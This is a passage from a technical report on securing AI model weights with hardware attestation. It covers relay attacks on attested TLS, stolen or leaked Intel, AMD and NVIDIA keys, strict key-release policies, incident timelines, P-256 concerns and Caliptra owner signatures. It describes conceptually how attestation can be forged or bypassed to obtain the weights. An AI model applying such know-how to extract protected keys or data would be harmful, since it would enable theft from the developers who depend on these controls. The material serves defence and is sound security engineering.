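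The drawbacks of using a TPM are minor for model weights. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had flaws of their own and are slow, taking about 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce a signed statement. But loading a large model takes far longer, and a flaw in the TPM doesn't release the data key if the service still applies every other rule.

The TPM's signature and the CPU's attestation report must authenticate the same request. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid identity and valid attestation evidence aren't enough if they authenticate different endpoints. An attacker could combine a real server's signature with a forged report from somewhere else. To prevent this, the TPM should sign the loader's fresh public key, which the CPU's report also covers. Someone who controls the server can still use its TPM to sign a false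 request.

### The relay weakness reported in July 2026

The same problem affects attested TLS, which combines attestation with TLS, the protocol that encrypts most internet connections. In July 2026, news outlets reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found a weakness in attested TLS. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) lists Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast among the affected products.

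A TLS connection begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on encryption keys. Some products send the attestation report during the handshake and include in the report a value meant to tie it to that connection. Sardar (2026) illustrates the simplest attack, on a design where this value is a random number chosen by the client. The attacker answers the client's connection and passes the number to a genuine machine, which returns a valid report containing it. The attacker forwards the report to the client, which accepts it and sends its secrets to the attacker.

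In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues used ProVerif, a program that analyses mathematical models of security protocols, to test seven ways of tying the report to the connection. All seven allowed relay attacks. Four didn't even tie the report to the first secret the two sides share, and none tied it to the keys that later encrypt the application's data. The researchers recommend attesting after the handshake, when those keys exist. They told the first affected company in October 2025, and by September 2026 another company, Privasys, had switched its software to this approach.

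People disagree about how serious the weakness is. Sardar and colleagues stress that the attack doesn't need physical access and call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from a company that sells confidential computing software, argues that one way of binding attestation to a connection needs replacing, not the whole technology. According to Sakurai, an attacker can succeed by forwarding the report if it contains only a random number. If the report also covers the server's certificate, the attacker needs a private key from inside the protected machine or the key that signs that machine's reports.

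A developer can avoid most of this problem by encrypting the data key with the public key covered by the report, as in the AMD example at the start. An attacker who forwards the report then can't decrypt the data key without the loader's private key. A service is more exposed if it checks the report and then relies on TLS alone to protect the data key.

Releasing the weight key only to known machines stops an attacker from using a private key extracted from their own server, because that server's chip isn't enrolled and its reports will fail. They would have to extract a key from a server in the fleet. Sakurai argues that good physical security prevents this, but a bug in the loader could leak the key without anyone touching the hardware.

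### Prepare for a forged report that passes

If a forged report passes every check on its contents, the developer depends on controls outside the chip. Physical custody of the fleet's servers prevents an attacker from extracting their keys. Intel treats such physical attacks as out of scope, even though *TEE.fail* (2025) showed that they work on its Xeon 6 processors, so the customer has to find this protection elsewhere. Flashbots distinguishes the operator of the virtual machine, the manager of the host, and the owner of the hardware and building. A developer that rents servers should find out which company fills each role and whose staff can open the racks.

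If the service accepts connections only from the fleet's private network, an outsider can't submit a forged report, even a perfect forgery. The service can also compare requests with planned restarts. A fleet of 1,000 servers that each restart once a month would make about 33 requests a day, so an unplanned request, or a second one from a server that is already running, should be easy to notice.

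Limits on outbound traffic are useful only if they cover the encrypted weights. A thief can send a 32-byte data key out over almost any connection, but also needs the encrypted files, which are as large as the model. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte. Copying that much data takes a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and more than nine days at ten megabits per second. Keeping the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage removes this protection.

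### Two policies for a fleet of 1,000 servers

A developer might have a fleet of 1,000 servers, each with two CPUs and eight GPUs. If the CPUs are from AMD, the developer should enrol both in each server, because each processor has its own identifier. Intel registers a server with several processors as a single platform, so each Intel server needs only one CPU enrolment.

| | AMD fleet | Intel fleet |
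|---|---|---|
| CPU enrolments | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| GPU enrolments | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Total at the start | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| New CPU keys after each security update | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| New CPU keys in a year with four updates | 8,000 | 4,000 |

The developer has to automate enrolment because nobody will check 2,000 new keys by hand. The enrolment software needs as much protection as the release policy, because anyone who can add a chip to the list can give themselves the data key. Changes to the software or its rules should require two people.

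The table shows who gets the data key under a loose policy and a strict one in each of the six failures described earlier. In every case, the failure affects the CPU vendor, and the attacker has a copy of the encrypted weights and knows the approved measurement. The loose policy applies only the first three rules and accepts requests from the internet. The strict policy applies all eight, records public keys and requires a signature from a separate TPM. "Inside help" means control of a server in the fleet and, where necessary, physical access to it.

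| Failure | Loose policy | Strict policy, no inside help | Strict policy, with inside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen root or intermediate key | Attacker | Nobody | Nobody |
| Stolen store of chip secrets | Attacker | Nobody | Attacker |
| Stolen firmware signing key | Attacker | Nobody | Attacker |
| Harmful update signed by the vendor | Attacker | Only the fleet's servers, whose firmware would need a way to send the key out | Attacker |
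| One device key from one chip | Attacker | Nobody, because the chip isn't enrolled | Attacker, using a chip from the fleet |
| False revocation answer for a stolen device key | Attacker | Nobody | Nobody, if the developer has removed the chip from its list |

Under the loose policy, any one of the six vendor failures is enough to give an outsider the key. Under the strict policy, none of them is enough alone, but four still work with help from an insider. Someone with the stolen chip secrets passes every check on the CPU, so only GPU enrolment, the TPM and the network limits stand in the way. Someone who controls a server in the fleet can get past all three. The strict policy therefore still requires trusting the people who run the data centre, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

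If the stolen root key were NVIDIA's, a fake GPU attached to a genuine virtual machine would pass the loose policy. It would fail the strict one because it can't sign with an enrolled key.

### How this compares with published guidance

RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defined security levels by the attackers a developer can withstand. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft with contributors from Anthropic and OpenAI, sets out requirements for the highest level, Security Level 5. This level is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft compares such an operation to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

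The draft goes well beyond the eight rules. It puts systems with direct access to weights in "Weight Enclaves", each in a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Nobody may run code there until it has been tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth is meant to prevent theft "even if other security measures fail", and larger transfers must travel on encrypted storage devices. GPUs and similar chips must support attestation, but the design doesn't depend on it. The draft covers training and internal use, so a developer can't follow all of it for a model served over the internet, but could still adopt the bandwidth limit and the rules on who may enter the building.

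The draft also calls for screening vendors' staff who have access to hardware development environments or critical components. It says "External developer personnel are assigned Sensitivity Levels", the same scale it uses for an AI company's own employees. This is the right aim, but AMD or NVIDIA would have to agree to it, and probably only their largest customers have enough influence to ask. Screening the few people who can use root and firmware signing keys would be more realistic than screening every engineer.

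Thiergart and colleagues also want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, partly to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware. That test would find a broken signature check but not malicious firmware signed with the vendor's real key.

Other guidance is less demanding. RAND's security guide page *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* lists AMD SEV and Intel TDX among off-the-shelf solutions and doesn't discuss whether to trust their makers. It also repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that stores digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". TEE.fail and DDRop contradict that claim. Bartock and colleagues suggest a release policy might require an approved model version, up-to-date firmware and verified hardware, but someone with the vendor's root key could forge a report that meets all three conditions.

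## Plan for a vendor key that leaks or stops being secure

Strict release conditions limit what a thief can do with a vendor's key, but the developer also needs a plan in case a key leaks or stops being secure. The developer can take the most useful first steps without the vendor's help, and the vendor's repair can take months or be impossible.

### Who finds out first

Researchers normally report a flaw to the vendor in private. The vendor then prepares a fix with server makers and cloud companies, and the public learns last. AMD sent its EntrySign fix to customers 48 days before public disclosure. According to *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, researchers told Intel about AepicLeak, a flaw that exposed SGX signing keys, on December 5, 2021, 247 days before the public learned of it. A developer that rents servers should have a contract requiring the cloud provider to pass on warnings about such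 flaws as soon as it is allowed to.

The theft of a key may go unreported. The first sign could be an entry in the developer's own logs, such as a key request from a server that is already running. Somebody should check those logs every day, along with the vendors' security bulletins, revocation lists and reference values.

Intel's forum is also worth watching, because staff announce changes to the attestation service there. In *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*, Scott_R_Intel explained that Intel's data had wrongly listed some servers as needing a BIOS update when they needed only a lesser one. If many servers are suddenly rejected, the vendor may therefore have made an error, and the plan should name someone who can check.

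### What the developer can do without the vendor

The quickest response is to stop releasing the data key. Machines that already have the weights keep serving customers, but a machine that restarts can't return to service. In the 1,000-server fleet described earlier, a complete stop would take about 33 servers out of service a day. A stop of a few hours would affect few servers, so the person on duty should be able to order one without asking permission.

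The developer can then remove the affected chips from its enrolment list, whether that means one server or a whole processor generation. This only blocks future releases, so if the failure also lets a host read memory, the developer has to shut down the affected machines too.

Changing the data key takes more care. Cloud key services often use "rotation" to mean replacing the outer key that encrypts the data key. This leaves the data key and the encrypted weights unchanged, so it doesn't stop a thief who already has the data key. The developer has to create a new data key, re-encrypt the weights with it and delete the old files. Rewriting a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes, but the job handles decrypted weights, so it should run on a machine the failure doesn't affect.

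Even this helps only if the thief hasn't yet copied the encrypted files. A thief who has both the files and the old key can decrypt that copy whatever the developer does later. Once decrypted, the weights work on any suitable computer without a key, and the developer can't cancel them as it would a stolen password. Using a separate data key for each model version at least prevents one theft from exposing the next model.

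### What each vendor can repair

Intel calls its repair process TCB recovery, after the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that has to work correctly for the protection to hold. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that Intel adds new signed components, which everyone involved then has to deploy. Intel starts by publishing a new TCB level, the set of version numbers that counts as current. Fortanix, a confidential computing company, says that with every security update Intel signs a new summary of secure and insecure versions, which verifiers use to find servers that haven't installed the update.

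An outdated server can still produce a valid quote. Intel reports the server's status as current, out of date, or current but poorly configured, and the customer decides whether to trust it. The release policy should therefore specify what happens for each status. To apply the newest rules, a verifier should set Intel's "update" option to "early" or request the newest data by number.

Chips can also outlast Intel's support. Intel stops providing updates to the broad market after a product's end-of-servicing date, though it may sell extended support. A developer should retire a chip before that date or pay for the extension.

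After AMD fixes a flaw and raises a firmware version number, the developer has to fetch new VCEK certificates and raise the minimum version in its policy. AMD's revocation list is less precise, since it may only be able to exclude a whole product.

An NVIDIA GPU whose device identity key has leaked can't get a new one, so it has to leave the fleet.

Intel distinguishes between parts that software or CPU firmware can update and parts that nobody can change, such as the CPU's logic. The same distinction applies to all three vendors:

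| What failed | What the vendor can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Updatable firmware or microcode | Fix the code and raise its version | Anything the attacker took before the fix |
| A PCK or VCEK, but not the secret behind it | Raise a version so the chip derives a new key | A valid certificate for the old key |
| A secret in the fuses | Revoke or stop certifying the chip, where possible | The exposed secret, for the life of the chip |
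| Boot ROM or CPU logic | Sometimes work around the flaw in later firmware | The flaw itself |
| A vendor root key | Create a new root and certify chips under it | Every verifier that still trusts the old root |

### When somebody extracts a PCK

Intel designed TCB recovery for flaws in its components. Intel doesn't appear to have published a procedure for a server whose firmware is current but whose PCK someone has extracted, as the TEE.fail researchers did. In the Intel forum thread *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, which has no visible reply, a customer named Elod asked what Intel officially supports in this case, whether a stolen key requires a full TCB recovery, and when verifiers would start rejecting the key. Elod worried that someone could extract a key from a second-hand processor years before its new owner installed it.

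Other Intel documents suggest that resetting the platform keys is a partial answer. On a server with several processors, a reset produces a new PCK that the thief can't calculate from the old one. Intel's *Encountered Error* recommends a BIOS update and a reset for servers that still appear out of date after a recovery, so owners already use resets for other reasons. A reset also makes data sealed under the old keys unreadable. On a single-processor server, the PCK comes from the fuses, so the owner has to wait for Intel to raise a version number.

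Neither method cancels the old certificate, which can last about seven years. Intel must revoke it, or the developer must remove the old public key from its own list. Within 12 days of TEE.fail, Intel had a revocation list that blocked the researchers' forged quotes, so it can act quickly when an attack is public and the keys are known. A developer should still get written answers to Elod's questions before buying servers, including whether a physical inspection and a locked rack are enough once the keys have been reset.

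### How long trust has taken to lapse

Unpatched machines can keep passing attestation long after an attack becomes public. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* examined the Secret Network, a blockchain that used SGX to keep transactions private. Every server's enclave held the same master key, much as every copy of a loader receives the same data key. The AepicLeak attack and code for carrying it out became public on August 9, 2022, but Intel's attestation service kept accepting unpatched machines to give their makers time to release updates.

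An attacker could buy an inexpensive vulnerable PC, follow the network's ordinary instructions to join, and receive an encrypted copy of the master key. Joining was the only urgent step, because the attacker could extract the key offline at any later time.

The researchers warned the network's developers on October 1, and the developers stopped new registrations three days later. The network had remained open to the attack for 56 days after public disclosure. The developers estimated that 4% of registered servers were potentially vulnerable, which excludes attackers who had hidden their machines. The developers were still building a way to change the master key, and nobody could be sure whether someone had already taken it. Anyone with the key could read every past transaction on the current chain.

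Intel had planned to stop treating unpatched machines as current on March 7, 2023, but it changed the date to November 29, 2022, even though popular servers and desktops would not get their updates until January 2023. The researchers also looked at six common SGX flaws and found that computer makers took almost two months after disclosure to release BIOS updates. Some products received an update before disclosure, while others waited several months or never got one.

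The table counts days from the first private report to the vendor.

| Flaw | Fix | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AepicLeak (Intel) | Day 359, when Intel's service began to require it | Day 247 |
| EntrySign (AMD) | Day 83, when AMD sent it to customers | Day 131 |
| MilanLaunchy (AMD) | None for the boot ROM | Day 126 |

Intel's response to the Gemini Lake wrapping key in 2026 was even milder. It only added a reference to a security advisory, at first for just one version of the chip, which was already past its normal support period. Intel's caution is understandable, because cutting off the whole family would have hurt honest owners. But a developer protecting model weights has different priorities and shouldn't keep accepting a chip just because the vendor does.

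### When the mathematics fails

Even if a vendor guards a private key perfectly, an attacker could still get it by finding a way to calculate it from the public key. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The next day, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, but wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

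Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said on December 5 that they had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They didn't name the algorithms either, but said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers.

Outsiders have looked for clues in guidance that the National Security Agency (NSA) published with the warning. The guidance tells operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, and to use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA for root keys that can't yet move to post-quantum algorithms. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less convinced, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified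 P-384 and large RSA keys.

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier cautioned that cryptographers may call an algorithm broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is still impractical. Cloudflare's chief executive, who said his company had received a briefing, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected.

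Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) somewhat supports Valsorda's reading. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys on March 15, 2027, 102 days after the announcement. Google didn't say that anyone had broken P-256, but giving websites so little time suggests it has a specific concern.

### Which algorithms the vendors use

P-256 matters for attestation because Intel's whole certificate chain uses it. Intel's 2020 specification uses it for the root, both intermediate authorities, the key for firmware security data and every PCK. Intel also signs its revocation lists with P-256. AMD's certificate specification uses RSA for the upper keys and P-384 for the VCEK, and NVIDIA's open-source verifier is written for P-384.

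| Vendor | Attestation reports | Root certificate | Firmware signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | P-256 | P-256 | RSA, with 3,072-bit keys for enclaves and the TDX module |
| AMD | P-384 | RSA, 4,096-bit | RSA, with key lengths that vary by component |
| NVIDIA | P-384 | P-384 | Probably 3,072-bit RSA, judging by field sizes in its Linux driver |

If somebody could break P-256 in practice, they could calculate Intel's private root key from the public key in every verifier. This would be worse than a stolen root key because the attacker could also calculate each server's private key, so recording the servers' public keys would no longer protect against impersonation. The attacker could also sign false revocation lists. The remaining protection would come from checks that don't use P-256, such as GPU enrolment, network limits and a TPM signature made with a different algorithm.

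Intel and AMD could probably move many existing chips to new signature algorithms. The secrets in the chips' fuses are random numbers, so updated firmware could derive a different type of key from them. The vendors would then have to certify the new keys under a new root. NVIDIA's task looks harder because it certified each GPU's permanent identity key at the factory.

Firmware checks in a boot ROM can't change after manufacture. After EntrySign, AMD replaced the faulty hash in its microcode check by updating the Secure Processor firmware, but the boot ROM still checks that firmware in the old way. Hurst recommends asking a vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm that a device uses to verify firmware. If that requires replacing the board, the customer can still choose another product.

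After adding a new root, the developer also has to delete the old one from its verifier. As Hurst points out, anyone who can forge certificates under the old root can still fool every client that trusts it. The developer can delete the old root only after all its servers have certificates under the new one.

### The move to post-quantum signatures

Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will drop SGX after its next server processors and add post-quantum cryptography to TDX. Intel's current design needs SGX to sign TDX quotes, so Intel has to replace that step anyway, and that would be a good time to abandon P-256. Intel plans to support existing SGX servers into the early 2030s. A developer should ask whether and when those servers will get post-quantum signatures on their quotes and certificates.

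The obvious replacement is ML-DSA, the post-quantum signature standard from the US agency NIST. Anthropic published an attack on related mathematics in November 2026, but *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attack poses no immediate threat. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and told organisations to move to them faster. According to Soghoian, NIST also promised a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms.

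Government deadlines give the vendors some reason to hurry. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes a January 1 deadline for US national security systems, and a June executive order set a 2031 deadline for signatures on other important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to quantum-resistant cryptography in the first half of 2027. But neither company can replace Intel's root key, so either could finish its migration and still depend on P-256.

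The developer can fix one weakness now. If the key release service uses elliptic-curve encryption to send the data key to the loader, an attacker who recorded the message and copied the encrypted weights might be able to decrypt them years later with a quantum computer. To guard against this, the developer can add ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum method for agreeing on keys, to the existing method. The format of the attestation report doesn't have to change, because the report contains a hash of the public key instead of the key itself, and the hash is the same length for any algorithm.

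### Two leaks, day by day

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 two-processor Intel servers under the strict policy. On day 0, a stranger posts a private key online, and the developer notices the next day. The leaked key is the PCK of a server in the fleet in one version of the exercise, and Intel's root key in the other.

The exercise assumes that Intel would take 12 days for revocation, as after TEE.fail, and 102 days for a new root, the notice that Google gave for P-256. No chip vendor is publicly known to have replaced an attestation root in an emergency.

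| Day | One server's PCK | Intel's root key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remove the server from the list and shut it down; the other 999 carry on | Stop all releases and postpone restarts |
| 2 | Compare past key releases with planned restarts; change the data key if any don't match | Go back to copies of Intel's data from before the leak; check the recorded public keys |
| 3 | Inspect the server for signs of tampering | Resume releases, but only to servers whose public keys the developer had already recorded |
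| 12 | Intel's revocation list includes the old certificate | A revocation list doesn't help, because the thief can sign one too |
| 30 | Return the server after a reset and a new enrolment, or scrap it | Continue without accepting any new Intel certificates |
| 102 | No further action | Install Intel's new root, enrol every server again and delete the old root |

If the PCK leaks, the developer has to check logs from before day 0 too, because the thief may have had the key for months before posting it. If the logs show a release nobody can explain, and someone could have copied the encrypted files, the developer should assume the weights have been stolen.

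If the root key is stolen, the developer can't maintain a complete stop for long. If servers kept restarting on schedule, about 100 would be out of service after three days and the whole fleet after a month, long before a new root arrived. The developer can resume on day 3 only because it took each public key directly from the server, and the stolen root doesn't reveal the matching private keys. Under the loose policy, it would have no record of those public keys, so it would have to close the service or send trusted staff to load the data key into each server by hand.

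## Reduce how much rests on any one vendor

If Intel's root key leaked, a developer could limit the damage but would still have to wait for Intel to replace the key. The developer can reduce this dependence in advance so that one company's failure doesn't expose the weights. Most ways to do this shift trust to another party, which may not be more trustworthy.

| Measure | Who the developer trusts afterwards | Main cost | Available now? |
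|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware that needs the owner's signature too | The vendor for the chip and its certificates; the vendor and the server's owner for firmware | Reviewing and signing every update | One AMD processor family includes the technology, but AMD hasn't said whether owners can use this feature |
| Published firmware and outside reviews | The vendor for whatever stays closed, and the reviewers | Skilled engineers' time | Yes, for part of the firmware |
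| Chips designed by the cloud provider or developer | The cloud provider, or the developer's own staff | Adapting software to another chip | Yes, but most of these accelerators don't appear to offer attestation |
| Reports from two vendors | Either vendor, unless both fail, for key release; both vendors for running machines | More complex checks and enrolment | Yes, with an Intel or AMD CPU and an NVIDIA GPU |
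| Weights split between two vendors' machines | Either vendor, unless both fail, for the complete model | Slower service and two sets of software | The developer would have to build it |
| Outbound limits and physical custody | Network engineers, guards and technicians | Slow transfers and less use of rented servers | Yes |

### Firmware that needs two signatures

Chips normally run any firmware the vendor has signed. Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that starts first and measures the rest, can also require the server owner's signature. Chipmakers build Caliptra into their own processors, and anyone can read its circuit design and firmware. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the project in 2022, according to ksayid in *Microsoft Azure Security*.

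The specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, and its companion documents describe a check that works roughly like this:

1. The vendor bundles the firmware images with a table of contents that lists each image's hash. A short header contains the hash of that table, so a signature on the header covers the whole bundle.
2. The vendor signs the header, and so does the owner. The bundle also contains the owner's public key.
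3. When the chip starts, Caliptra's permanent boot code checks both signatures. If the chip's fuses hold a hash of the owner's public key, the boot code rejects firmware signed with any other owner key.
4. Caliptra keeps the owner's key in memory until the next restart and requires both signatures on any update before then.
5. The boot code includes the owner's key in the certificate it issues for the firmware, so a distant verifier can see whose key approved it.

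The third step depends on the fuses being programmed. If they aren't, an attacker with the vendor's signing key can add their own owner signature and the chip will start. But the certificate will still show the attacker's owner key, which a verifier can reject.

Caliptra also derives its signing keys partly from a hash of the firmware, much as Shen and Qin proposed for AMD.

None of this helps if someone steals the vendor's root key. The vendor still certifies each chip's identity, so the thief could forge a certificate that names the right owner. The owner's signature also adds little if the owner signs every update on the day it arrives. On a rented server, the owner who signs updates is the cloud company, not the customer.

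The signature may also cover less firmware than a buyer expects. In Caliptra's passive mode, the chip's own boot code loads the rest of the firmware, and Caliptra only stores and reports measurements of it. In subsystem mode, Caliptra also authorises the other firmware before it runs. A developer should ask which mode a chip uses, because owner approval of Caliptra's own code wouldn't stop malicious code elsewhere on the chip.

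### A chip secret that the vendor never had

Caliptra could also help if a thief copies the vendor's store of chip secrets. After the chip arrives, the owner can burn random numbers into two 16-byte fuse slots. The chip then derives a new identity key from both its factory secret and the owner's numbers, so a thief who has only the factory secret can't calculate the new key.

The owner has to register the new key over a connection that an attacker can't intercept, because someone with the factory secret could still impersonate the chip during registration and register their own key. The specification has no general service for revoking these keys, so the owner needs its own list of accepted keys. With only two slots, the owner can't keep renewing the key, and a second-hand buyer may find both slots already used.

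The factory secret can come from the chip's random number generator, in which case the vendor needs to see only the public key. But the specification also lets the vendor supply the secret from outside, and a customer can't tell from a finished chip which method the factory used. Caliptra also encrypts the stored secret under a key that a class of devices shares. A developer should therefore ask the same question about this key that the attacks on Intel and AMD raised about shared secrets.

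### Which chips include Caliptra

AMD lists "Integrated Caliptra" as a feature of its EPYC 9006 server processors but not of earlier generations. WhatPSU's *AMD Unveils 6th Gen EPYC "Venice" Server Processors with Zen 6 Architecture* reports that AMD scheduled the first models for the fourth quarter of 2026. AMD's list doesn't specify Caliptra's mode, whether customers can program an owner key, or whether Caliptra helps sign the attestation reports of confidential virtual machines. If those reports still depend only on the VCEK, a developer gains much less from Caliptra.

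No GPU clearly includes Caliptra yet. NVIDIA helped found the project, but its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start from NVIDIA's own Foundation Security Processor. Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* lists a "silicon root of trust" for AMD's newest GPU but doesn't mention Caliptra.

Tenants may also eventually be able to certify a server's identity key themselves, which would let them recognise the server even if the vendor's root key later leaked. A conference preview by CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes work by Google and AMD engineers on a standard way for data centre operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on a device. Early adopters can already use it through vendor-specific messages, and the organisers expect Caliptra to support it.

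### What outside reviewers saw and found

Vendors have let a few large customers examine their firmware. Google has reviewed Intel TDX twice. Google Project Zero's *Technical report into Intel TDX* (2023) describes the first review, in which the team examined the source code for version 1.0 with Intel engineers before its release and confirmed ten vulnerabilities.

In 2025 Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel TDX, which added live migration and 34,862 lines of code. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* says that Intel supplied documentation and updated source code, and that this time the team had a machine to test attacks on. Google found five vulnerabilities in firmware that customers were already using. One let a malicious host take over a confidential virtual machine completely, and the other four leaked the TDX module's memory. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational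 Technologies* adds that Google reported another 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Intel has fixed all five vulnerabilities, and Google found no sign that anyone had used them against its customers.

Even this unusually thorough review didn't cover all the code that a developer relies on when it accepts a TDX quote. The reviewers couldn't see the source code of MCHECK, a program that runs as part of a microcode update. It confirms, among other things, that the server has correctly set up the protected memory range where the TDX module runs. Google calls MCHECK "undocumented, closed source, and complex". The team also left the enclave that signs quotes out of scope, along with side-channel attacks that reveal a machine's pattern of memory use.

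Intel published a joint review with Microsoft of TDX 1.5 that describes at least six vulnerabilities, and Google later found new ones in the same generation of TDX. In August 2026, six months after Google's report, Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) announced further flaws in TDX firmware that could let a malicious host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory.

Google reviewed AMD's Secure Processor and SEV-SNP in 2022. *AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing Security Review* (Cohen, Forshaw et al., 2022) describes a flaw that revealed launch secrets after a virtual machine was deactivated, and several mistakes in the firmware's cryptographic code. It names individual functions, which suggests that the reviewers worked from source code or something close to it. AMD's boot ROM, bootloader and microcode remain closed. AMD (2026) has since disclosed more flaws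 that its own staff and outside auditors found in EPYC processors, including one in a debugging interface that AMD rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity.

These results are a good reason to prefer reviewed firmware, since each review removed flaws that an attacker could have found. They are weaker evidence that few flaws remain, because later reviewers kept finding more. They provide little evidence about deliberate backdoors, which an insider could place in the parts that reviewers couldn't see.

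### Reproducible and attested builds

Published source code is useful only if the chip runs the same code. With a reproducible build, anyone can compile the source and get exactly the vendor's file. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person can expose a substitution by getting a different result and publishing it. A developer can therefore rely on other people's rebuilds as well as its own.

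Many programs don't compile identically twice. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) offers an alternative in which a confidential virtual machine compiles the program and the processor signs a record of the source, tools and result. This works well for a developer's own loader, because the people who run the build servers can no longer alter it. But it works poorly for checking a CPU vendor's firmware, because the evidence depends on a signature from a chip that runs that vendor's firmware.

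### Chips designed by the cloud provider or developer

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple all design processors. A developer that uses their chips no longer has to rely on NVIDIA's keys and code, and can sometimes avoid Intel's and AMD's too. But it then has to trust the chip's designer in the same way, and some of these companies also run the data centre.

If Amazon makes the chip, owns the building and runs the hypervisor, it can do alone what would otherwise take collusion between a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer. Amazon's Nitro Enclaves produce attestation documents that depend on Amazon's own certificates, as Arko and Asad note. A customer that already trusts Amazon may accept this, but the attestation can't protect the customer from Amazon.

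Many of these accelerators don't appear to offer attested protection for weights. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, by elsiejang1, surveyed public documents and found that only NVIDIA's accelerators had confidential computing built into the chip. AMD has since announced a trusted execution environment for its newest GPU.

| Accelerator | Attested protection on the chip | Whom the developer trusts |
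|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell | Yes | NVIDIA |
| AMD MI455X | Announced | AMD |
| Google TPU | Root of trust and secure boot, but no confidential computing in the documents surveyed | Google |
| Amazon Trainium and Inferentia | None in the documents surveyed; Amazon can attest software on the host | Amazon |
| Microsoft Maia | Not mentioned in Microsoft's overview of its chips | Microsoft |

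A Google representative confirmed at a workshop in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing, and said more demand might put it on the roadmap. Google DeepMind had listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" under its highest security level in May 2024. Gloria Z reports that Google's design for private AI services mentions TPU enclaves, so Google may have protections for its own use that it doesn't offer to customers. Apple also uses its own chips for a private AI service, but it doesn't rent those servers to other developers.

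A developer can connect an accelerator that lacks confidential computing to a confidential virtual machine on a CPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a fallback and acknowledge that it isn't airtight. The weights still have to be readable on the accelerator, where the CPU's protection doesn't reach. This affects more than a few unusual deployments, because Anthropic uses Trainium, Inferentia and TPUs as well as NVIDIA's GPUs, and a thief would look for the least protected copy of the weights.

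Microsoft's own hardware may be more useful as a second check than as a replacement. According to *Microsoft Announces New Custom CPU Powered by Arm*, Microsoft's Cobalt 200 processor uses Arm's technology for confidential virtual machines. Microsoft also builds a hardware security module into Cobalt 200 systems and has published the module's design, as *Enforcing trust and transparency* explains. If Microsoft put the same module in a server with an Intel or AMD processor, a key in the module could provide the second credential that a strict release policy requires, though Microsoft's staff would become part of the inventory.

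A developer that designs its own chip shifts trust from the vendor to its own staff. Attestation was supposed to keep these people away from the weights, but the developer can at least screen them, require two people to approve each use of a signing key, and review the logs. Few companies can afford to design a chip, and most would still need outside help. OpenAI, for example, is working with Broadcom on its custom chips, so it would have to ask Broadcom many of the questions it now asks NVIDIA.

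### The arithmetic of two vendors

Suppose that each of two vendors has a 1% chance, over some period, of a failure that lets an attacker forge its attestation reports. The 1% is only for illustration, since nobody has the data to estimate the real figure. If the failures are independent:

P(both fail) = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (0.99 × 0.99) = 0.0199, or about 2%

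If each vendor has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, independently of the other, a key release service that requires valid reports from both has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exposed. Accepting a report from either vendor raises that chance to about 1 in 50.

Developers often adopt the second policy unintentionally. A company that buys both Intel and AMD servers to avoid shortages, and releases the weights to either kind, has doubled its risk. Using a different data key for each kind of server doesn't help, because both keys decrypt copies of the same model. If servers from any of four vendors can receive the weights, the risk rises to about 3.9%.

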